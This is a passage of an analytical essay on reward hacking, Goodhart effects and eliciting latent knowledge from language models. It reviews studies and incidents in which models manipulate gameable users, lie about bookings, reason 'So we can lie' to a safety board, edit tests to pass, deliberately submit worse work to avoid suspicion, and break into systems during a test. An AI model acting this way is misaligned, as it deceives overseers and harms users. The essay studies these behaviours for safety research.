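Researchers can test a small version of the problem by training a probe on easy questions and checking whether it is still accurate on hard ones. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations. It has much the same role as the reporter in the SmartVault.

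In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob did. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 of these models by training eight original models on each of 12 sets of questions. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

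The score was the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 on average. Probes trained on Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on his hard questions, while probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores, although its training included no hard questions and none of Bob's. But probes that read a model's later layers, nearer its output, sometimes copied the model's wrong answers.

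This is encouraging, but the design made the task easier than the one in the SmartVault, because the same training that taught these models Bob's mistakes also taught them the right answers under Alice's name. A model trained only on a rater's judgments would have no separate source of right answers like Alice.

Later tests have been less favourable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalized significantly worse once a task required a few more steps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four in Llama 3.3 70B but missed sycophantic lies. They transferred to sycophantic lies much better in models before chat training, which suggests that chat training changed how the models represent these lies. Probes trained on every kind of statement at once did well on all of them, but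 training one requires labelled examples of sycophantic lies.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well elicitation methods work when a feature other than truth is prominent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of mathematics problems, and stated in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The stated agreement reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding stray punctuation to one solution changed it by less than 5 points for most methods. In a test of whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

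No method was reliable across all the tests, but a probe trained only on simple comparisons of size did much better on one of them, which required ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version. If larger models generally do better at this, as they also did among the quirky models, generalization from easy questions may improve as models become more capable.

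These experiments extract information from a model or prompt it, without retraining it on ratings, so they don't show which policy RLHF would find. They do show that models often contain information about truth that can be extracted, and that a method meant to extract it can extract what someone believes instead. This makes the fourth premise plausible but doesn't prove it.

### More cameras, better raters and the worst case

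Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors and attentive raters but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool them all, and nobody could be sure in advance when it would. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Better labels have a similar limit. Suppose a person operates the vault herself, tampers with the camera using one of a hundred software faults that a person could think of, and then labels the footage. An onlooker might never consider that fault, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker would get the label wrong. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred faults. It would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the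 reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. It would still go wrong wherever the AI had learned something that people could not learn with reasonable resources, even with help.

For this reason, Christiano and colleagues reject any method if they can describe even one possible case where it fails. They fear that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method that passes this test exists.

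A method can be useful without passing this test. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why other researchers are optimistic. Training on easy questions may generalize to hard ones, or weaker AI systems, whose work people can check, may help them solve the problem before stronger systems arrive. Mallen and colleagues add that a way of reading a model's knowledge can help even if it is no more accurate than human raters, provided it makes different mistakes.

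Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) provide some practical support in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. One of the most effective ways to uncover the secrets was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. This helped auditors guess the secret in all three settings tested, though that doesn't guarantee it would work on a future model.

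In those experiments the researchers knew the secret, so they could tell when a method had worked. Canavan and colleagues warn that on questions beyond human ability, a method could fail without anyone noticing. Success in practice is therefore a good reason to use a method on drug trials, where someone can check the paper, but a weaker reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

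### A change of regime without a hostile goal

In Garrabrant's taxonomy, the human simulator is a case of regime change, one of the two forms of extremal effect. Its reports are true when the doctor can judge the question, but when she can't, it still reports what she would believe, whether or not it is true. By trying many drafts, best-of-n finds false reports that she will approve, but a human simulator can write one at the first attempt because it has a model of her.

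This also resembles the causal effect, because the truth about the trial affects the human simulator's answer only through the evidence it predicts the doctor will see.

Manheim and Garrabrant call an effect adversarial only if it involves a goal that conflicts with the developer's, and the human simulator doesn't need one. It may have learned to answer "what would a person conclude?" when the developer meant "what is true?". Even the AI in the SmartVault could tamper with the camera without any wish to deceive, because it searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and hacking the camera is one of them. A model comes closer to being an adversary if it uses its predictions about the doctor to decide what she gets to see.

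## Adversarial effects, where the model predicts and exploits the rater

A model that can predict the doctor's judgment might use the prediction for its own purposes. That would be an adversarial effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant attribute to an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Such an agent acts with the metric in mind, but it can use the same mechanisms as the other three effects. It can make random errors matter more, steer reports towards subjects the doctor judges badly, or change what she sees.

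### Campbell's law and the cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three adversarial cases. They name one after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more it invites corruption. Here the agent already has a goal and knows which metric the regulator will use:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

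For rated reports, X is anything other than truth that affects the rating, such as the quality of the writing. The agent makes X high in cases that serve its goal and low in cases that don't. This may achieve nothing by itself, but it helps the agent once the regulator starts selecting.

Suppose a model acts to increase sales of heart drugs. For each of many drug trials, the developer asks it for one report saying the drug works ("yes") and one saying it doesn't ("no"), then delivers whichever a doctor rates higher. Half of the drugs work. The doctor gives a false, badly written report 5 points, and adds 2 points if a report is true and 3 if it is well written. If each report has an independent 50% chance of being well written, the doctor rates the true one higher 75% of the time. If the model instead writes every "yes" well and every "no" badly, the doctor always rates "yes" higher, by 10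 points to 5 when the drug works and by 8 to 7 when it doesn't. Only half of the delivered reports are then true. The model made the same claims in both cases, so a check for false claims across everything it wrote would find no change.

In the two cobra effects, the regulator changes what the agent wants, usually through an incentive:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant, as the snake breeders did with the supply of cobras. A model would do this if it hid the table of deaths from the doctor. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among options, for example by choosing the wording that the doctor is most likely to approve.

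The cobra effects fit a model trained on ratings better than Campbell's law does, because the training gives the model its reason to seek high ratings. Campbell's law fits a model that got its goal elsewhere, perhaps from a drug company's instructions, and knows that someone will rate its reports. The comparison with a bounty is still loose, because snake breeders lose interest when the payments stop, whereas training changes the model in ways that remain after the doctor stops rating. Training may also give the model only habits that used to earn high ratings, without giving it the goal of getting them.

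### Three degrees of exploitation

A false report that exploits the doctor's weaknesses can come from three quite different models:

- Blind exploitation: training has found a weakness in the doctor, but the model has no representation of it. The model writes "hazard ratio" because reports containing the phrase scored well.
- Prediction: the model works out what the doctor will believe and reports that, as a human simulator does.
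- Strategic exploitation: the model has an aim, such as promoting the drug, avoiding further training or getting high scores for their own sake, and uses its predictions about the doctor to achieve it.

All three models might write the same report and get the same rating. Suppose the developer then replaces the doctor with a statistician who reads every table, and tells the models about the change. The blind model keeps writing "hazard ratio". The predicting model switches to the true answer, because that is what the statistician will believe. The strategic model might also switch, but return to promoting the drug when it predicts that nobody is rating it.

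On a strict reading of Manheim and Garrabrant, only strategic exploitation is adversarial. A looser reading includes prediction, since a model that predicts the rater also fits its reports to that rater's mistakes. If blind exploitation counted too, nearly every extremal and causal effect in a trained model would be adversarial, and the term would not help distinguish these effects.

Garrabrant's AI example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is the treacherous turn, in which an AI does what people want during training, while it lacks the power to take over, and later pursues its own goal. Its good behaviour in training is the proxy, and the AI has a strategic reason to keep behaving well until people stop relying on that proxy.

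### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Suppose the doctor has a false-approval rate of 1%, meaning that she judges 1% of false reports true. Most developers would consider her an excellent rater. But suppose a model wants to convince her that the drug saves lives, can word this claim in many ways, and can predict her verdict on each wording. If her mistakes depend on the wording and are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n wordings would get past her is

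1 − (1 − false-approval rate)^n

If the doctor wrongly approves 1% of false wordings, a model that considers 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding one she approves, and a model that considers 1,000 has a chance of almost 100%. If she wrongly approved only 0.1%, the model that considers 1,000 would still have a 63% chance. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-approval rate of about one in 20,000, and doubling the number of wordings would halve the required rate.

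Unlike best-of-n, this search happens before the doctor sees anything. She reads one report, and the developer has no rejected drafts that would reveal the search.

Even imperfect predictions can work. Suppose the model picks 90% of the false wordings that the doctor would approve, but also 1% of those she would reject. Among 1,000 false wordings, it will almost certainly pick at least one, and she will approve about 48% of those it picks, compared with 1% of false wordings overall.

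The search achieves little if the doctor ignores the wording and checks the claim against the paper. She will still make some mistakes, perhaps because the paper has a misprint, but rewording the claim won't affect them. The table shows how often a model that predicts her perfectly can get a given false claim approved.

| How the doctor judges a false claim | 1 wording | 100 wordings | 1,000 wordings |
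|---|---|---|---|
| By its wording, approving 1% of wordings | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| By its wording, approving 0.1% of wordings | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Checks 90% of claims without error; judges the rest by wording, approving 10% of wordings | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Checks every claim, but is wrong about 1% of them however they are worded | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An ordinary test with one wording per claim gives three of these doctors the same score. A developer would have to show them many wordings of the same false claim to tell them apart. The ordinary test can also rank raters in the wrong order. A doctor who is wrong about 5% of false claims, however they are worded, has five times the error rate on this test of a doctor who approves 1% of the wordings of each false claim. But the first doctor is far safer against a model that can consider 1,000 wordings.

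Checking claims offers less protection if the model can choose which false claim to make. To promote the drug, it could make a false claim about survival, side effects, a subgroup of patients or an earlier trial. If 100 different false claims would each promote the drug, and the doctor has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one, the model again has a 63% chance of finding one she would believe.

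*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that keeping the proxy secret may help, as when an employer doesn't tell staff how it measures their work. Suppose the model knows that one of two doctors will rate its report, but not which. Each doctor approves 1% of false wordings, and their errors are independent. With 1,000 wordings to choose from, the model gets a false claim approved about 55% of the time, compared with almost 100% if it knew who the rater was. Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary, which might infer the hidden proxy.

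### Training on feedback from users who can be manipulated

Someone who chats with a model often reveals things about themselves that help it predict their feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such feedback. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on this feedback in four settings:

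- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded support for it. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- Booking: the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better feedback later if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
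- Politics: users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking setting is closest to the drug trial, because the model made a false report about something the user couldn't check. It also had good evidence from the error message that the report was false.

Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of "gameable" users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, as long as something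 else distinguished the gameable users from the rest.

An average would hide this behaviour, because the model still gives good advice in 98% of conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. A test of truthfulness could also miss false reports if it contained none of the cues that trigger them.

The researchers tried two main remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would think the remedy had worked.

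In the second, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognized most of the openly harmful conversations, but the trained model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

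Training is enough to explain the change of tactics in the booking setting, although the change looks like an opponent's countermove. Once the filter had removed the lies, discouraging the user was among the best-rated behaviours left. The model could also have learned to treat gameable users differently without having an aim, by associating certain descriptions with certain rewards.

Williams and colleagues also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. Training hadn't included any written reasoning, so these justifications were a side effect. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", and caution that what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. The experiment is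 therefore much better evidence that training can make a model target a few vulnerable raters than that the model does so intentionally.

The study had no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can only exploit weaknesses common among raters. A doctor loses some of this protection if she chats with the model while rating it.

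### Models that reason about how they are scored

Recent models sometimes discuss their scoring in the reasoning they write before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied an early version of OpenAI's o3 during training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. The model increasingly speculated about how someone might score or monitor its work, even when the task didn't mention scoring or monitoring. In tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, the share of responses in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in reasoning about scoring and oversight, which also occurred in a test where the length stayed about the same.

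One of the tests is similar to rating reports. The model fills in a survey privately, then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too eager for power. In one passage, the model noted that the board couldn't check the copy, concluded "So we can lie", and then wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers. The model was reasoning about what a rater can verify, and about giving a report it would know to be false.

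However, misaligned behaviour in this test was about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, even though the model reasoned more about oversight. So a model may think more about its scoring without exploiting it more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a malicious persona, and they couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model acted as it did. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes similar reasoning, with several layers of "they would want me to think", that "permits nearly any interpretation".

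Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. But these counts miss anything the model doesn't write down. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, the share of responses with reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released o3, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing this reasoning down.

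A way around this problem is to change what a model believes about its scoring and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 from the same training run, again without safety training:

1. They wrote documents in which OpenAI's grader, the automatic process that scores the model during training, rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
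2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but needed to break the promise to finish.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The documents had to describe the grader's preference as conflicting with the leadership's. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing and followed the grader to serve them.

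| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. If it had been breaking promises out of blind habit, it would have broken them about equally often in both cases. A test with falsified logs gave a similar result. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model recalled what the leadership wanted, called its planned promise "explicit deception", and made it anyway. This transcript is unusually direct evidence that a model knew its statement was false.

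Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the tests. They used documents to plant beliefs about a grader's harmless preferences in coding style, such as how to build a list. The model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that at least the first model had learned to follow graders generally, as well as to edit tests.

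These experiments don't show whether the models had an aim of their own. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes blind exploitation but includes both prediction and strategic exploitation. It also covers a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it only to protect some other goal. The evidence from o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the model in other ways. The grader was also automated, not a person judging whether a report was true.

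Some incidents look more strategic. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

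### Reflexes or pursuit

Most faults people notice in everyday use may involve no prediction or strategy. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same when the evidence changes, whereas a model pursuing a reward adapts.

His main example is the mannered writing style of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which he suspects the model learned because an AI judge rewarded it. A user can convince the model that the style doesn't impress them, and the model can even explain why, but it keeps writing the same way. A model trying to please this user would change its style. A model that padded its reports with citations to please the doctor would likewise stop once she said she distrusted long lists of citations, while a model that padded them by reflex might agree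 with her and keep adding more.

Nostalgebraist accepts that models also pursue rewards flexibly, but thinks they do so mainly in situations that look like graded tests. He reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating very often in its tests, doesn't cheat in his daily work. In the comments, Schoen objected that this gives too much weight to personal experience and that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and was arguing about which situations bring this out. Another commenter thought the difference might be between long, unsupervised runs and short ones with frequent human checks. Another objection was that more varied training could make reflexes respond to more and more features of a situation, until they were hard to distinguish from the flexible pursuit of rewards.

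The reflex explanation seems sufficient for most rated reports. A model can pad a report with citations or agree with the user without representing the doctor's weaknesses, and Williams's model could have learned by association to single out gameable users. The explanation is not sufficient for the late version of o3, which acted differently when only its beliefs about the grader had changed.

If the model has a reflex that exploits a weakness in the doctor's ratings, the developer can correct the ratings for that weakness and retrain, although retraining may produce a reflex that exploits another. A model that predicts the doctor, however, can switch to another weakness without retraining, as soon as it learns what she now checks. If models pursue rewards mainly when a task looks graded, what they tell a doctor who is obviously rating them may also be a poor guide to what they tell a patient.

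## A disputed experiment on whether training for approval teaches models to mislead

Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to exploit simulated users, but they had designed the feedback to be exploitable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training for approval also teaches models to mislead real people. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs, although no more of them were correct, and people became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that faults in the training may explain much of this result.

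### Stories, programs and three rewards

The study used two tasks with answers that a computer could check. The first was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduced the four choices to the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so a random guess would be right half the time. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task was APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The model had to write a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

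Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is 1 if the answer or program is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, and the only one of the three that normally steers the training.

In the terms used so far, these are truth, the rating and the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues could only compare reward models with one another, but this study could also measure how far the raters' judgments were from the truth.

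The researchers trained two reward models for the stories, a task-specific one on 8,525 human judgments of answers with arguments and a general one on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between true correctness and human ratings.

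Both language models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered questions about stories and DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. Each learned to imitate examples before reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization.

Thirty-five people hired on the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated the answers about stories. They had three minutes for each and could see the passage, both choices and the model's argument. Ten students who knew Python rated the programs, with ten minutes for each and a tool for running their own tests. The researchers had dropped people who did badly in a trial, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. They paid raters more for correct judgments and didn't tell them whether an answer or program came from before or after RLHF. Raters gave their confidence that each answer or program was correct, and anything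 above 50% counted as approval.

### Where the extra approval went

| Setting | Approval | Correctness | Rater error | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

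Chandna and colleagues report that correctness in the second setting was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. For the programs, they measured a starting accuracy of 35%, which they describe as similar to the original study's.

The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong could not have affected the comparison.

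The other columns show which reports gained the extra approval. A rater's error is either approving a false report or rejecting a true one. The change in approved false reports, as a share of all reports, is therefore

(change in approval + change in rater error − change in correctness) / 2

With the general reward model, approved false reports rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points and approved true reports by 0.1 point, so practically all of the extra approval went to false reports. The estimates for the other two settings assume that correctness stayed the same. With the task-specific reward model, approved false reports rose by about 11 points and approved true reports fell by about 5. With the programs, approved false reports rose by about 14 points and approved true reports hardly changed.

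A few gullible raters can't explain the increase in errors, because the error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programs. The result for programs has the weakest statistical support of the three (p = 0.049) because it rests on ten people. Raters also didn't try less hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

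### What convinced the raters

In one story, a doctor examines an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. The correct explanation is that Parks's people have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that his disguise was too good, and made up a quotation from the doctor to support this. Before training, the quotation ended in nonsense and a rater rejected it. After training it was fluent, and a rater accepted it as direct evidence despite being able to check it against the story.

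The model already fabricated material before RLHF, but the training made its fabrications more convincing. The trained model also chose real passages that seemed to support its answer, and it argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

On programming tasks, RLHF led to code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was laid out so clearly that the fault was easy to find. Other trained programs were better than the originals. On a problem about winter tyres, the trained model's program passed 44.7% of the full set, compared with 34.2% for the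 original, and it also passed three tests written by a rater. Some of the false approvals may simply reflect programs whose only remaining mistakes were subtle.

### Rewarding the truth, and a probe that failed

In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the oracle reward and had people rate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it had under the training reward. On stories, the arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded good ones, and raters often said they were unsure. On programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. So reinforcement learning does not have to make false reports much more convincing, and the developer's choice of reward makes a large difference.

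Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading reports from the model's internal activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3% at recognizing flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when its prompt contained a trigger. Wen and colleagues built a stronger version of that probe and tuned it extensively. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but it was not much better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

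They conclude that tests on deliberately corrupted models are a poor guide to misleading behaviour that emerges by accident. Another possibility is that the model writes faulty programs without representing the fault, which would leave a probe with nothing to detect. A sleeper agent responds to a trigger, so its internal state probably does differ between sabotaged and honest code.

### What the models could see

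Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study. They re-ran the story experiment with the general reward model and got the original pattern, with the training reward rising and correctness falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. Even the published model from before RLHF answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that does this is hardly using the story to choose its answer, and the code suggested why:

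- The reward models never received the story. They got the question, the two choices and the model's answer with its argument, so they could judge how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it.
- The language model received only the opening of each story. The program cut stories at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer.

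In terms of the drug trial, the model had the first page of the paper, and the reward model had not even the abstract.

The original paper does not discuss either restriction. A table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs to both the task-specific reward model and the language model, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens. Programs had the same length limit, which may have encouraged dense code.

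Chandna and colleagues then fixed the story experiment. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Reward hacking, by which they mean that training reward rises while correctness falls, no longer occurred.

This shows that training against a reward model can make reports truer if both models have the evidence, but it doesn't show which of the changes was responsible. The new instructions also describe a checker, which the original raters didn't have, that marks each quotation as genuine or not. It would expose an invention like the one about Parks.

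### The ablation and its limits

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues took the story away from the reward model again and shortened it for the language model, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not come back.

Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but lack of access isn't enough to produce the reward hacking. Something about the older model or the original instructions must also have mattered. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original result is fragile, which seems right. But this finding conflicts with their own summary, where they attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the two restrictions on what the models saw.

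The ablation is also weak evidence about whether people would be misled. In the original experiment, correctness fell by 1.8 points, from just above chance to about chance. A model that stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would not count as reward hacking in the re-examination, but it would still be misleading by Wen and colleagues' standard, which is that approval rises out of proportion to correctness. The re-examination had no human raters, who would be needed to settle the question.

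The re-examination covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem but did not test it, and they examined the programming experiment without repairing it. Each repaired run took eight specialized processors about three days, which limited how many variations they could try. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll co-authored the study of gameable users. They doubt that this experiment shows how often the incentive takes effect in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

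### The reply

The forum version of the re-examination, from December 2025, includes a reply in which the original authors defend the restrictions as realistic. They argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without access to the article is a fair stand-in for them. They say earlier research on supervising AI also used judges who could not read the whole text. They add that common training software often cuts inputs short, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this.

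They also defend the word "unintended". They had built flaws into the reward, but hadn't instructed the model to deceive anyone, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that using an exploitable reward doesn't make the exploitation intentional, and that whether a behaviour is intended is a matter of degree.

The second defence is stronger than the first. Nobody asked for fabricated quotations, and real developers use flawed rewards without meaning to. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier research had aids such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward models had nothing comparable. Even a rater with three minutes can look up one quotation. The judgments behind the task-specific reward model also came from people with no time limit, so leaving out text is an odd way to represent time pressure.

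The reply also describes the study as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study the flaw's effects. Building one is reasonable, but the original paper contrasts itself with such work and says that its misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Someone who read only the paper would have expected the reward model to have access to the story. The 2026 ICLR version repeats the criticism without the reply.

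### Bluffing or concealing

A model that argues for the wrong answer about Parks may be concealing the right answer or bluffing. It is concealing if it has read the whole story and internally represents the right answer, and bluffing if it never saw the relevant page but argues confidently anyway. A developer can reduce bluffing by giving the model the evidence and rewarding it for expressing uncertainty, but supplying the evidence doesn't address concealment, because a concealing model already has it.

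The evidence from the stories suggests that the model was bluffing rather than hiding answers it knew. Its accuracy began at about 52% on questions where guessing gives 50%, most of the shortened stories didn't contain the answer, and the re-run models chose nearly the same letter every time. Bluffing is still dishonest by the definition in *Truthful AI*, but it isn't evidence of latent knowledge.

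However, correctness on the stories improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded true answers instead of convincing ones. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could find some useful clue, perhaps in the opening or in the wording of the answer choices. The model trained for approval may then have failed to use a little of the available information, but that would not show that it knew an answer and argued against it.

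The programming result is harder to classify. Most problem descriptions were complete, so the model usually had the information it needed, although it may have lacked the skill to use it. Chandna and colleagues write in their forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect on programming. The probe's failure could be a result of bluffing or of a flaw in the probe itself.

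### The result under the four effects

A regressional effect cannot explain the main finding, because fresh raters judged the reports. Their random errors had no part in training the model, so those errors would not consistently favour its false reports over the original model's.

An extremal effect is hard to establish for the stories, because the ratings would have to track truth before training. A reward model without the story could judge only how plausible an answer was, so its scores probably tracked truth weakly from the start. The human raters did have the story, but the correlation between their approval and the truth was also low before RLHF, and it was nearly zero afterwards. If half the answers are true and raters approve half of all answers, which is only roughly right, their error rate of 40.8% before RLHF corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, and the 48.2% afterwards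 to about 0.04. With the task-specific reward model, the raters' error rate after RLHF was above 50%.

The causal effect fits the experiment best. Making a quotation smoother raises the rating without making the answer more correct. Passing a few easy tests normally suggests that a program is correct, but the training reward taught the model to pass such tests without making the program correct. Less readable code also led raters to rely more on the tests that the programs were best at passing.

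The study's results can be explained without an adversary. The training reward consisted of easy tests much like the raters' own, so a model could learn to pass such tests without representing the raters, although Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict the tests people write.

### The missing experiment

The two studies ran only two of the four combinations of who sees the story.

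| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model doesn't see the story |
|---|---|---|
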